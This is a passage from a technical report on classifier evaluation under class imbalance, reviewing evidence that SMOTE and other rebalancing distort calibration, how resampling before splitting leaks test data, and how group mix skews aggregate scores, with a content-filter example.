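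Real data show the same pattern. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 data sets, using six learning algorithms on each, for 636 pairs of data set and algorithm. They resampled only the training part of each split, because resampling before the split puts information about test cases into the training data. They also computed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.

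| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| AUPRC | 34.3% |

SMOTE made the predicted probabilities worse, as measured by the Brier score, in 470 of the 636 pairs. It improved ranking, measured by AUROC, in no more than about half of them.

The benchmark also tested simpler remedies. With random forests and gradient boosting, the researchers kept the natural training data and chose the threshold that gave the best G-mean on held-back training cases. The resulting G-mean was higher than SMOTE's by a median of about 0.04 for both learners. Class weights performed about the same as SMOTE on AUROC, AUPRC, G-mean and the Brier score. The same group tested SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered the model's AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its AUPRC by 0.032.

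Few of the papers that propose new resampling methods could have shown this. Of the 71 studies in the audit, one used class weighting as a baseline, three moved the threshold, and none reported calibration. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 concluded that their own was the best overall. A gain in G-mean over an untreated model with a threshold of 0.5 could come from a better classifier or only from a shifted threshold, and this was often the only comparison with an untreated model.

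### Calibration after rebalancing

The evidence on probabilities comes mostly from medicine, where doctors act on a patient's estimated risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and positives making up 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. The researchers ran each scenario 2,000 times, fitting logistic regression models to the natural data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, then testing them on 100,000 new cases. Rebalancing did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario.

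The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every prediction's log-odds to make the predictions right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. If balancing divides the odds by β, the intercept should be ln β, which is −4.6 for 1% positives, −2.2 for 10% and −0.85 for 30%. In the simulations, models trained on balanced data had median intercepts of −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower, respectively. Models trained on natural data stayed between −0.05 and 0.03.

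They also fitted models to data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours on or near an ovary, 20% of them malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether or not the training data were rebalanced. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic model trained on natural data had a true positive rate of 31% and a true negative rate of 96%. Rebalancing the data gave a true positive rate of 69% to 75% and a true negative rate of 74% to 78%, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. But the rebalanced models overstated the risk so much that their net benefit was negative at risk thresholds of 0.3 and above, where referring nobody for specialist treatment would have been better than following the model.

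More flexible methods than logistic regression might have behaved differently. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. They combined each with four resampling methods and with no resampling, and trained the 30 models on 2,000 data sets in each of 18 scenarios. In every scenario, the models with no correction for imbalance were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. The corrected models overestimated risk.

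Because simulated data are tidier than hospital records, Andersen and colleagues took ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes as rare as 1.9%. They invited the researchers who had developed several published models to retrain them, changing only the class mix of the training data. Resampling lowered the median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01. The study reports results for 15 models, each retrained with three kinds of resampling. In 43 of these 45 comparisons, the Brier score was worse than for the model trained on the original data. Both exceptions involve a model of cardiovascular death whose calibration intercept was −3.30 even before resampling. That is close to what full balancing would produce, so the "original" version may already have used class weights.

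Andersen and colleagues misstate the median loss in AUPRC as 0.1 for both random undersampling and random oversampling, and the abstract of the journal version, *Tipping the balance* (Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), repeats the error. The individual results give a median loss of about 0.01, and no listed model lost as much as 0.1.

Setting the measured intercepts from these clinical models beside ln β shows how well the formula predicts the damage, and where it fails:

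| Model | Share positive | ln β | Intercept after undersampling | Intercept after SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer, logistic regression | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.50 | −1.32 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

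Undersampling shifted the intercept by roughly the amount the formula predicts in every model. SMOTE did the same in the logistic models but shifted it much less in the two tree-based ones. A likely reason is that a flexible model with many features can learn that the synthetic cases lie in narrow strips between real positives, and so raises its predictions mainly there. A gradient boosting model of sepsis survival with only three inputs (age, sex and number of sepsis episodes) could not separate real from synthetic cases, and its intercept shifted by the full amount under SMOTE too.

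Other researchers have mostly found the same harm. Intharah and colleagues searched a medical database and found 14 studies that compared a model's calibration with and without oversampling. Nine reported worse calibration after oversampling, four reported no harm and one had mixed results.

### Where rebalancing helps

The best evidence for oversampling is Kovács's 2019 benchmark, which Intharah and colleagues summarise. He ran 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets with four learners: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. On average, every learner did better on every score with SMOTE than without it. The mean AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for the decision tree. Moving the threshold can't raise AUROC, so SMOTE must have improved the ranking for these learners.

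Single decision trees have trouble with rare classes because pruning, which removes branches to prevent overfitting, tends to cut the branches that describe only a few positives. Extra positives make those branches large enough to survive. Kovács did not test random forests, gradient boosting, class weights or tuned thresholds. In a 2022 preprint, Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared balancing methods across weak and strong learners and concluded that balancing helped the weak learners but did not improve the strong learners' predictions. Kovács's results are therefore a reason to consider oversampling when the model must be a single tree, perhaps because people need to read it. If another learner is allowed, switching to a stronger one would usually help more.

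Rebalancing occasionally improves the AUROC of even a strong learner. One of the models that Andersen and colleagues retrained was a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, 1.85% of them positive. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Undersampling can also save computation. With ten million cases and a prevalence of 1%, keeping all 100,000 positives and an equal number of negatives cuts the training set to 2% of its size. Epidemiologists have long done something similar to reduce the cost of collecting data. In a case-control study, they recruit most or all of the people who have a disease and only a sample of those who don't. Logistic regression works well with such samples. If the log-odds in the full population are a + bx, the log-odds in the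 sample are a − ln β + bx, so the coefficients b still estimate the same quantities, and adding ln β to the fitted intercept recovers an estimate of a.

Undersampling makes estimates less precise, especially when positives are few. In one of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' scenarios, it left an average of 25 positives and 25 negatives for a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge. Keeping more negatives improves precision and distorts the predicted probabilities less. At a prevalence of 1%, keeping four negatives per positive makes β, the fraction of negatives kept, 4/99. A predicted 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 3.9%, compared with 1% when the classes are balanced.

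In the single-author preprint *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) defends SMOTE on a different ground, arguing that it worsens calibration only slightly. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public data sets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive. Liu measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its share of positives, weighted by the number of cases in the bin.

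| Training method | ECE | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural data | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |

SMOTE did little harm to calibration here, which is consistent with the clinical results, where it also shifted the predictions of two tree ensembles only slightly. But it would be risky to expect the same when positives are rare. Four of Liu's five data sets are at least 23% positive, so balancing changes little. The fifth is 1.4% positive, and on it SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.019. That average error of 1.9 percentage points is small in absolute terms but larger than the prevalence.

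On the same data set, undersampling raised the ECE to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the undersampled training set, about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly (0.397). But that comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of class mix, since both training sets had the same distorted mix. The right control would have been a small sample with the natural 1.4% rate. The class mix alone could account for the result, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data and predicted 50% for every case would have an ECE of 0.486.

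### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to fit a function that corrects a model's predicted probabilities. Liu reports that one recalibration step removes the harm of resampling. But Carriero and colleagues report that recalibration sometimes fails, and they keep that conclusion in the journal version, *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025).

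Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which adds the same amount to every prediction's log-odds. This works if resampling has shifted every prediction equally, but it can't correct predictions that are also too extreme. The calibration slope is the factor by which the log-odds must be multiplied to correct their spread. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, an intercept adjustment brought the median intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the scenario where the model failed to converge. However, the models trained after SMOTE still had slopes below 1. Carriero and colleagues fitted the adjustment on the same data they used for scoring, so a poor estimate of the intercept doesn't explain the cases where the adjustment failed.

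Liu used two more flexible methods. Platt scaling adjusts both the intercept and the slope, and isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases. Liu fitted both on 30% of the training data, which was held out at natural prevalence. Platt scaling cut the SMOTE models' ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025.

So the two findings can both be right, and a developer who has to recalibrate should adjust at least the intercept and the slope. But Liu's results do not show that resampling followed by recalibration is a good procedure. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the study did not test whether recalibration also repairs undersampling. It also did not test recalibration on the models trained on natural data. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated before any resampling (ECE 0.082), and Platt scaling might have improved it just as much. The recalibrated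 SMOTE models had an AUROC of 0.848 and an F1 of 0.511, both slightly below the untreated models, so they had lost the advantages that were supposed to justify SMOTE, partly because recalibration used up training data.

A developer might hope to avoid setting data aside by using the formula for p instead. For random undersampling that is reasonable. The formula fails for SMOTE because it assumes pure label shift between the training data and the real population. By Bayes' theorem, the real odds at an input x are

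(π / (1 − π)) × f₁(x) / f₀(x)

where f₁ and f₀ describe how common x is among positives and among negatives. Random undersampling changes only the first factor, by a known amount. SMOTE also replaces f₁ with a new distribution g, made up of the real positives and the synthetic ones, so the learned odds are the real odds times (1/β) × g(x) / f₁(x). The last ratio differs from one x to another, and no single value of β can cancel it.

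g is less spread out than f₁. If SMOTE chose partners at random from all the positives, the synthetic cases would have the same mean as the real ones but only two thirds of their variance, because (1 − λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. SMOTE chooses near neighbours instead, so the variance shrinks less. Blagus and Lusa reported the same effect in 2013 for data with many features, where SMOTE preserved the class means but reduced the variability. SMOTE therefore puts too many synthetic cases in the middle of the positive class and too few at its edge.

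When Liu applied the formula to gradient boosting models trained after SMOTE, their ECE did not improve (0.090 before, 0.096 after). On one data set, used to predict income from census records, it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that the change in f₁ explains this result. The models' predictions may also have shifted less than the formula assumes, so that the correction overshot. In the 48-hour mortality model, for example, SMOTE moved the intercept by only about 0.3, and subtracting the full 3.03 from the log-odds would leave the predicted odds about 14 times too low on average. Applying the formula after random oversampling, which copies positives without changing f₁, would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the developer has to measure the distortion on real cases.

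### An order of choices

The first choice should be to train the strongest available learner on the natural data and choose the threshold deliberately. If the probabilities are calibrated and a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + c). If they aren't calibrated, the developer can recalibrate them or pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost on validation data, separate from the test set. Andersen et al. and Intharah et al. both recommend starting this way. No alternative consistently beat this approach in the benchmarks with strong learners.

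If a learner still ignores the positives, class weighting is the next option. It discards no data and adds no synthetic data, and it performed as well as SMOTE in Intharah and colleagues' comparison with strong learners. The resulting probabilities need the same checks as after resampling. Liu recommends class weights when calibrated probabilities are needed, because they barely raised the ECE in that study. That result did not hold for the suicide model, so it does not carry over to every learner and level of imbalance.

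Resampling is the last option, for cases where the full data set is too large to train on or the learner must be weak. The developer should resample only within the training data, then recalibrate the model on cases at natural prevalence. The recalibrated model should then be compared, on a measure fixed in advance, with one trained on natural data and recalibrated in the same way. Without that comparison, a higher G-mean is no reason to prefer the resampled model.

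This advice rests mainly on tabular data, with two classes and one row of features per case. For deep image classifiers with many rare classes, Intharah and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues (2020), who learned the features from data in its natural proportions and rebalanced only when retraining the final classification step, which worked better than rebalancing from the start. Rebalancing by group has a different purpose, to stop a model from neglecting small groups, and evidence about rebalancing classes doesn't establish whether it works.

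The filter's developers have few harmful requests and an almost unlimited supply of benign ones, so they might reasonably undersample the benign requests to save computation. If they train on every harmful request in their logs and a random tenth of the benign ones, β is 0.1. They want to flag requests at a real probability of 4.8%, which corresponds to a classifier output of 33%, so they can set the threshold there without balancing the classes any further. They would still need to check the corrected probabilities against labelled requests at the natural prevalence.

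## Keeping resampling out of the test data

Resampling can spoil a test in two ways. If developers resample before they split the data, copies or near-copies of test cases end up in the training set, and the test partly measures memorization. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the training data. If they split first and then rebalance the test set too, nothing leaks, but the scores measure performance on a population that doesn't exist. Resampling the whole data set before splitting it usually causes both problems.

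### How copies turn a test into a memory check

Suppose a data set has 20 positives and 180 negatives, and its features are pure noise, so no classifier can really beat chance. The developers copy each positive until it appears 10 times, which gives 200 positive rows, and then randomly assign 80% of all rows to training and 20% to the test set. Each positive row in the test set has nine identical copies. The probability that all nine also landed in the test set is about 0.2⁹, or 1 in 2 million, so practically every test positive has an identical row in training.

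A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. In this test it labels every positive correctly, because each one has a copy in the training set. Negatives have no copies. The training set holds about 144 negatives and 20 distinct positives, so the nearest neighbour of a test negative is a positive about 12% of the time (20 / 164). The true positive rate is therefore 100%, the false positive rate is 12%, and balanced accuracy is 94%, even though the features are noise. If the developers had split the data before resampling, the classifier would have flagged about 10% of each class, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

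SMOTE creates each synthetic case between two neighbouring positives, its parents. The synthetic case is not an exact copy of either, but its distance from the nearer parent averages a quarter of the distance between the two. If the data are split at random after SMOTE, the training set contains synthetic cases made from real positives in the test set. Many of the test positives are also synthetic, and with an 80:20 split, each has a 96% chance of having at least one parent in the training set.

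Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that applying SMOTE before splitting the data can inflate AUROC. They generated 10,000 random points with five features each and labelled 10% of them positive at random. The AUROC was 0.49 without SMOTE, 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, and 0.95 with SMOTE applied before the split.

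Class weighting adds no rows, so it can't leak in this way. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on telephone customers who cancel their contracts, ran the same badly ordered pipeline with SMOTE and with class weighting, and only SMOTE inflated the score.

### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

A public database released in 2008 contains recordings of the uterus's electrical activity from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine learning studies that used it, many with near-perfect results, although predicting preterm birth is far from solved in practice. They considered the evaluation sound in only three. Eleven of the other studies appeared to have oversampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

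They rebuilt all eleven methods, filling in missing details as optimistically as they could. Six of these studies had reported an AUROC for the full set of recordings:

| Classifier and oversampler | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampled before split | Rebuilt, oversampled after split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
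| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

ADASYN is a SMOTE variant that adds more cases around the positives that are hardest to learn. After a correct split, all eleven methods had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Choosing the best of 19 oversamplers and tuning it raised the highest AUROC to only 0.65.

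The reconstruction is indirect evidence of what the original researchers did. But in these six studies the published scores are 31 to 47 percentage points higher than the correctly measured ones, and Vandewiele and colleagues think small differences in implementation are very unlikely to explain near-perfect results. Intharah and colleagues write that scores collapsed in more than 20 studies, but the 2020 preprint reproduces eleven.

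Correct oversampling raised the AUROC of every method by 2 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that it helps, because seven of the eleven models started below 0.5, which is worse than chance, and 38 positives are too few to measure such differences well. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the recordings to check how stable their estimates were, the AUROC of a typical single feature had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

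### Leakage can also change which method wins

*Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets* (Santos, Soares and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders on 86 data sets with 15 oversampling methods. It used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test part while the classifier trains on the other four. The table shows how far AUROC fell from the training part to the test part, and the test AUROC under the correct order.

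| Method | Drop, oversampled before split | Drop, oversampled in training folds only | Test AUROC, correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversampling | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.868 |
| Random oversampling | 0.018 | 0.097 | 0.855 |
| Random oversampling within clusters | 0.011 | 0.112 | 0.849 |

Developers often check for overfitting by comparing training and test scores, and treat a small drop as a good sign. When data are resampled before they are split, the drop is small because the test set repeats training cases. In the table, the method with the smallest drop under this order has the largest drop under the correct one.

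Resampling before the split also favours methods that make exact copies. Random oversampling was among the best methods in this order, with a test AUROC of at least 0.938. When applied after the split, it ranked 13th of 16, counting no oversampling as one of the methods. A developer who compared methods with leaky cross-validation would therefore risk choosing a bad one.

Inflation did not depend on the size of the data set or on how rare the positives were. It was smaller on easy tasks, where the score without leakage is already high and has little room to rise. The preterm recordings contain almost no usable signal, so their scores had much more room to rise. All 86 data sets had between 4 and 34 features, so these findings may not apply to images or text.

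### How common the errors are

Santos and colleagues noticed that papers about imbalanced data mostly split correctly, while papers that used oversampling to solve some other problem often did not. Intharah and colleagues put a number on this by sampling published applications of resampling. They drew 150 papers for full-text reading, 50 from each of three periods, and obtained 116, of which 110 were indeed applications. In those 110 papers:

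- 46 resampled the whole data set before splitting it, 41 resampled only the training data, and 23 did not say;
- 46 computed their reported results on resampled test data;
- 9 compared resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold;
- 2 assessed calibration;
- none reported results from deployment.

The two groups of 46 papers probably overlap heavily, because resampling all the data before splitting it also resamples the test data. The first group is 42% of the papers read, but the survey's estimate for all applications is 37.0% (95% interval 25.6% to 48.4%). The estimate is lower because about three quarters of all applications date from 2024 or later, and only 13 of the 39 papers read from that period had the leak, compared with 22 of 42 from 2021 to 2023. The real share could be higher, because the estimate counts papers that did not specify when they resampled as free of leakage.

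The survey is a preprint, and AI sessions coded the papers under the researchers' written rules. A second set of AI sessions, which did not see the first codes, agreed on 96.4% of the codes for these safeguards. The researchers checked only 86 of the final codes from the wider sample of 300 applications, and all were correct. They could not get the full text of 34 of the 150 papers, which may differ from the rest. Even so, at the lower end of the interval, about a quarter of applications would have this flaw.

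The direction of the bias is much less uncertain. Intharah and colleagues searched a medical database for studies that compared the two orders, and all eight they found reported inflated estimates when resampling came first. Demircioğlu (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, using 15 data sets of measurements from medical scans.

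### Rebalancing the test part after a clean split

The harm a rebalanced test set does depends on how the developers rebalanced it. Randomly discarding negatives does the least harm. It makes the estimate of the false positive rate less certain, but anyone who knows the real prevalence can still convert precision to its value at that prevalence.

Copying positives leaves the two rates unchanged but makes them look more certain than they are. Suppose the test data contain 100 positives and the classifier finds 80. The 95% interval for recall is 71% to 87%. If the developers copy the positives so that each appears 10 times, the classifier finds 800 of 1,000, and the usual formula gives an interval of 77% to 82%. The copies add no information about the classifier, because there are still only 100 independent positives.

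Applying SMOTE to the test data does more damage, because recall is then measured partly on synthetic cases. Few of these lie at the edge of the class, where classifiers tend to fail, so recall will often look too high. Adjusting for prevalence cannot correct this. Some SMOTE variants also delete real cases whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class. In test data, this removes the cases the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

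### The correct order of work

1. **Split by person or source.** All rows from one patient, user or recording go to the same side. Vandewiele and colleagues list two studies that cut recordings into segments, where a random split could put pieces of one recording on both sides. Such leakage needs no resampling at all. The test part keeps its natural proportions, and nobody uses it until the last step.
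2. **Resample inside each training fold.** In cross-validation, the developers divide the remaining data into folds, again by person or source. Each time, they resample only the folds used for training. The same rule applies to anything else the procedure learns from data, such as scaling or the selection of features.
3. **Choose the threshold and other settings on untouched validation data.** The held-out fold has natural proportions and contains no synthetic cases, so it can also serve for recalibration. The amount of resampling is a setting too. In 35 of the 71 method studies that Intharah and colleagues audited, researchers had chosen the configuration of their own method or the amount of resampling by looking at results on the evaluation data.
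4. **Test once, at natural proportions.** The developers retrain with the chosen settings on all the training data and run the result on the test part. If they go back and change something because of the score, the test part has become validation data and they need a new one.

Splitting the data before resampling can't make up for a shortage of positives. With 20 positives and an 80:20 split, the test set gets only four. A classifier that finds all four could still have a true recall as low as 47%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Testing on each fold in turn uses all 20, and if the classifier found every one, that lower limit would rise to roughly 86%.

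### Signs that a paper did it wrong

The easiest check is to count the positive cases. The preterm database has 38 preterm recordings, so a confusion matrix with 262 must include copies or synthetic cases. Recall can also be checked, because with 38 positives it can be 94.7% (36 / 38) or 97.4% (37 / 38), but not 96%. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this idea into a systematic test of whether reported scores are possible under the stated protocol, and applies it to the preterm studies. The test can expose a flaw without anyone rebuilding the model. It is harder when a paper averages over folds without saying how it formed them, because the checker has to consider every possible division of the cases.

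Other signs are less conclusive. A methods section may describe SMOTE as a preprocessing step and mention the split only afterwards. Oversampling alone may appear to raise AUROC by 40 points or more. Vandewiele and colleagues consider a gain that large highly unlikely, given average gains of 4% to 10% in Kovács's benchmark. A near-perfect score may rest on individually weak features. Vandewiele and colleagues report that the best single features in the preterm data had an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.65.

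If a paper doesn't say whether the researchers split the data before resampling it, readers can't tell whether the test data was resampled too. Of the 71 method studies, 34 say that they resampled only the training data, and 36 don't say whether they did. The remaining study reports numbers of synthetic cases that are possible only if the researchers oversampled the whole dataset before splitting it.

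### When an enriched test set is legitimate

An enriched test set, such as the filter's balanced test, contains a larger share of positives than the real population because the evaluators collected more of them. Enrichment is reasonable here. Only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, so the developers would have to label about a million random requests to find 1,000 harmful ones.

The extra positives must be real, distinct cases unrelated to any in the training data. The test cases in each class should also be a random sample of that class in the target population, which is harder to achieve. If the developers collect only harmful requests that an earlier filter caught, the test omits the ones that filter missed, and recall will probably look too high. If they write the benign requests themselves, they may leave out the awkward ones that cause false alarms in use. Deliberately choosing difficult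 benign requests makes the false positive rate higher than it would be in real traffic, though such a test can still help to compare two filters.

The report on an enriched test should say where the cases of each class came from. As with any test, it should also give the two rates, with their counts and intervals, and precision at the real prevalence. The developers have to estimate that prevalence from a separate random sample.

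Enrichment also distorts measured calibration, because it multiplies the odds of harm by 999 here, just as balancing the training data would. If a perfectly calibrated filter gives a group of requests a 1% probability of harm, about 91% of such requests in the enriched test would be harmful, and the filter would look badly calibrated. To check its probabilities, the developers should give each benign test request 999 times the weight of a harmful one.

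## Breaking the overall score down by group and source

A classifier's accuracy on a mixed population is a weighted average of its accuracies on the groups in that population. If group g makes up a share w_g of the cases and the classifier is right on a share a_g of that group, then

overall accuracy = Σ w_g × a_g

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the cases in one group and 70% in another. If 90% of the cases come from the first group, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. If each group supplies half the cases, its overall accuracy is 84%, even though only the weights have changed. A reader who sees only the 95.2% can't predict this drop, because a classifier that was right on 95.2% of each group would score 95.2% in both mixes.

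Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated a more extreme case with TabPFN. Two majority groups made up 90% of the training data and two minority groups made up 10%, while the test data had equal shares of all four. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst one. If it did about equally badly on both minority groups, its accuracy on the majority groups must have been nearly 100%, and a test set with the same mix of groups as the training data would have given an accuracy of about 93%.

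### Error rates depend on the mix too

The formula also works for the false positive rate, with each group weighted by its share of the negatives, and for the true positive rate, with each group weighted by its share of the positives.

An improved version of the filter might find 95% of harmful requests. Ordinary users send 99% of the benign requests it receives, and it flags 0.1% of those. Security professionals, who ask about malware and break-ins as part of their work, send the other 1%, and it flags 20% of those. The overall false positive rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%. If the company sells the filter to a customer where security professionals send 60% of the benign requests, that customer's false positive rate will be about 12%.

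Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful in both the company's traffic and the customer's. The filter's precision is 24% on the company's traffic, and converting by prevalence alone predicts 24% for the customer too, because the prevalence is the same. The customer's actual precision would be 0.8%. The prediction is wrong because the conversion assumes that benign requests have the same distribution in both, but the customer's are distributed differently. The developers should recompute the two rates with the customer's weights before applying the precision formula.

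Security professionals account for about two thirds of the false alarms, but they would be easy to overlook in the original test. A random sample of 1,000 benign requests would contain only about ten of their requests and three false alarms across all groups. Doctors who ask about lethal doses could be another such group.

### How much error rates vary in medicine

Researchers often evaluate the same medical test in many places, so they can check whether its sensitivity and specificity stay constant. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013) checked this using 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. About one in three of the meta-analyses had a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.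 In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. At that rate, specificity would be roughly 4 to 20 points lower in a population with 50% prevalence than in one with 10%.

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with a larger sample of 6,909 studies. They found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity as well as lower specificity, whereas Leeflang and colleagues had found no fixed pattern for sensitivity.

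A change in the mix of patients can produce both movements without any change in the test. The figures below are invented:

| Patients | Share who test positive | Share of patients, general practice | Share of patients, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Borderline, below the cutoff for the disease | 20% | 14% | 30% |
| Moderate disease | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Severe disease | 95% | 1% | 20% |

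In general practice, 6% of patients have the disease, and the test's sensitivity is 74.2% and its specificity 92.8%. In the hospital, 40% of patients have the disease, and sensitivity is 82.5% and specificity 87.5%. The hospital's diseased patients are more severely ill, so the test misses a smaller share of them. More of the hospital's patients without the disease are close to having it, so the test wrongly flags a larger share of them.

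The medical averages are not a sound basis for a correction formula. Prevalence doesn't cause the change in this example, and a different mix with the same 40% prevalence would give different rates. The studies in a meta-analysis may also differ in how they ran the test or confirmed the diagnosis. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the default assumption that rates stay constant when a test is used on a new population.

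A test for a single disease can perform differently in different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect* cites work by Moons and colleagues on an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The ratio of the test's true positive rate to its false positive rate was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, and 3.8 in those between 141 and 240. If 20% of each group had the disease, a positive result would be correct 81% of the time in the group with lower blood pressure and 49% of the time in the other.

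### When the mix decides which classifier wins

Suppose that a rival to the classifier above is right on 94% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one.

| Mix of the two groups | Original classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 95.2% | 93.6% |
| 50:50 | 84.0% | 92.0% |

The original scores higher overall only if the larger group makes up more than five sixths of the cases. A developer who picks a model from a leaderboard therefore also accepts the leaderboard's mix of groups.

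If one classifier is better in every group, it also has the higher overall accuracy, provided that both are tested on the same mix of groups. The mixes often differ when two companies each publish results on their own test data. A third classifier that is right on 96% of the first group and 65% of the second is worse than the original in both, but it would score 92.9% on a 90:10 test, compared with the original's 84% on a 50:50 test. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

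AUROC can mislead even when everyone uses the same test set. It compares positives with negatives, and in pooled data these pairs can include cases from different groups, which within-group AUROCs never compare. Suppose a classifier scores every case in group A higher than every case in group B, but scores cases randomly within each group. Group A contains 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

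| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | Probability that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9% | 0.5 |
| A | B | 81% | 1 |
| B | A | 1% | 0 |
| B | B | 9% | 0.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.90, although the classifier is no better than chance within either group. This classifier would score higher than one that ignored group membership and had an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups.

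The 0.90 is misleading if the classifier will be used on only one of the groups, because its AUROC there will be 0.5. It is not misleading if the classifier will be used on both groups in these proportions, since knowing which group a case comes from then helps to classify it. The risk of being misled is greatest when the groups result from how the evaluators assembled the test, with most of the harmful requests from one data set and most of the benign ones from another. A classifier could then score well by recognising which data set a request came from, so some evaluators hold out a whole data set at a time.

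### Subsets where better models do worse

Researchers who study distribution shift often train many models on the same data, then test each one on held-out data from the same source (in distribution) and on data from a new source (out of distribution). On most benchmarks, models that do better in distribution also do better out of distribution. Many researchers have concluded that models seldom rely on shortcuts that work only in the original source, such as recognising an animal by its usual background.

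Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling hides the exceptions. Two models show how this could happen:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 80% | 90% |
| Out of distribution, 60% of the images | 70% | 66% |
| Out of distribution, other 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Out of distribution, all images | 66% | 73.6% |

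Model 2 is better on the whole new data set but worse on most of its images. These figures are invented, but the researchers built a method, OODSelect, to find such subsets in real benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. OODSelect then gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights step by step to make the models' in-distribution accuracy correlate as negatively as possible with their accuracy on the selected examples, while keeping the selection close to a chosen size.

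The table gives the largest subset on which that correlation was −0.3 or lower.

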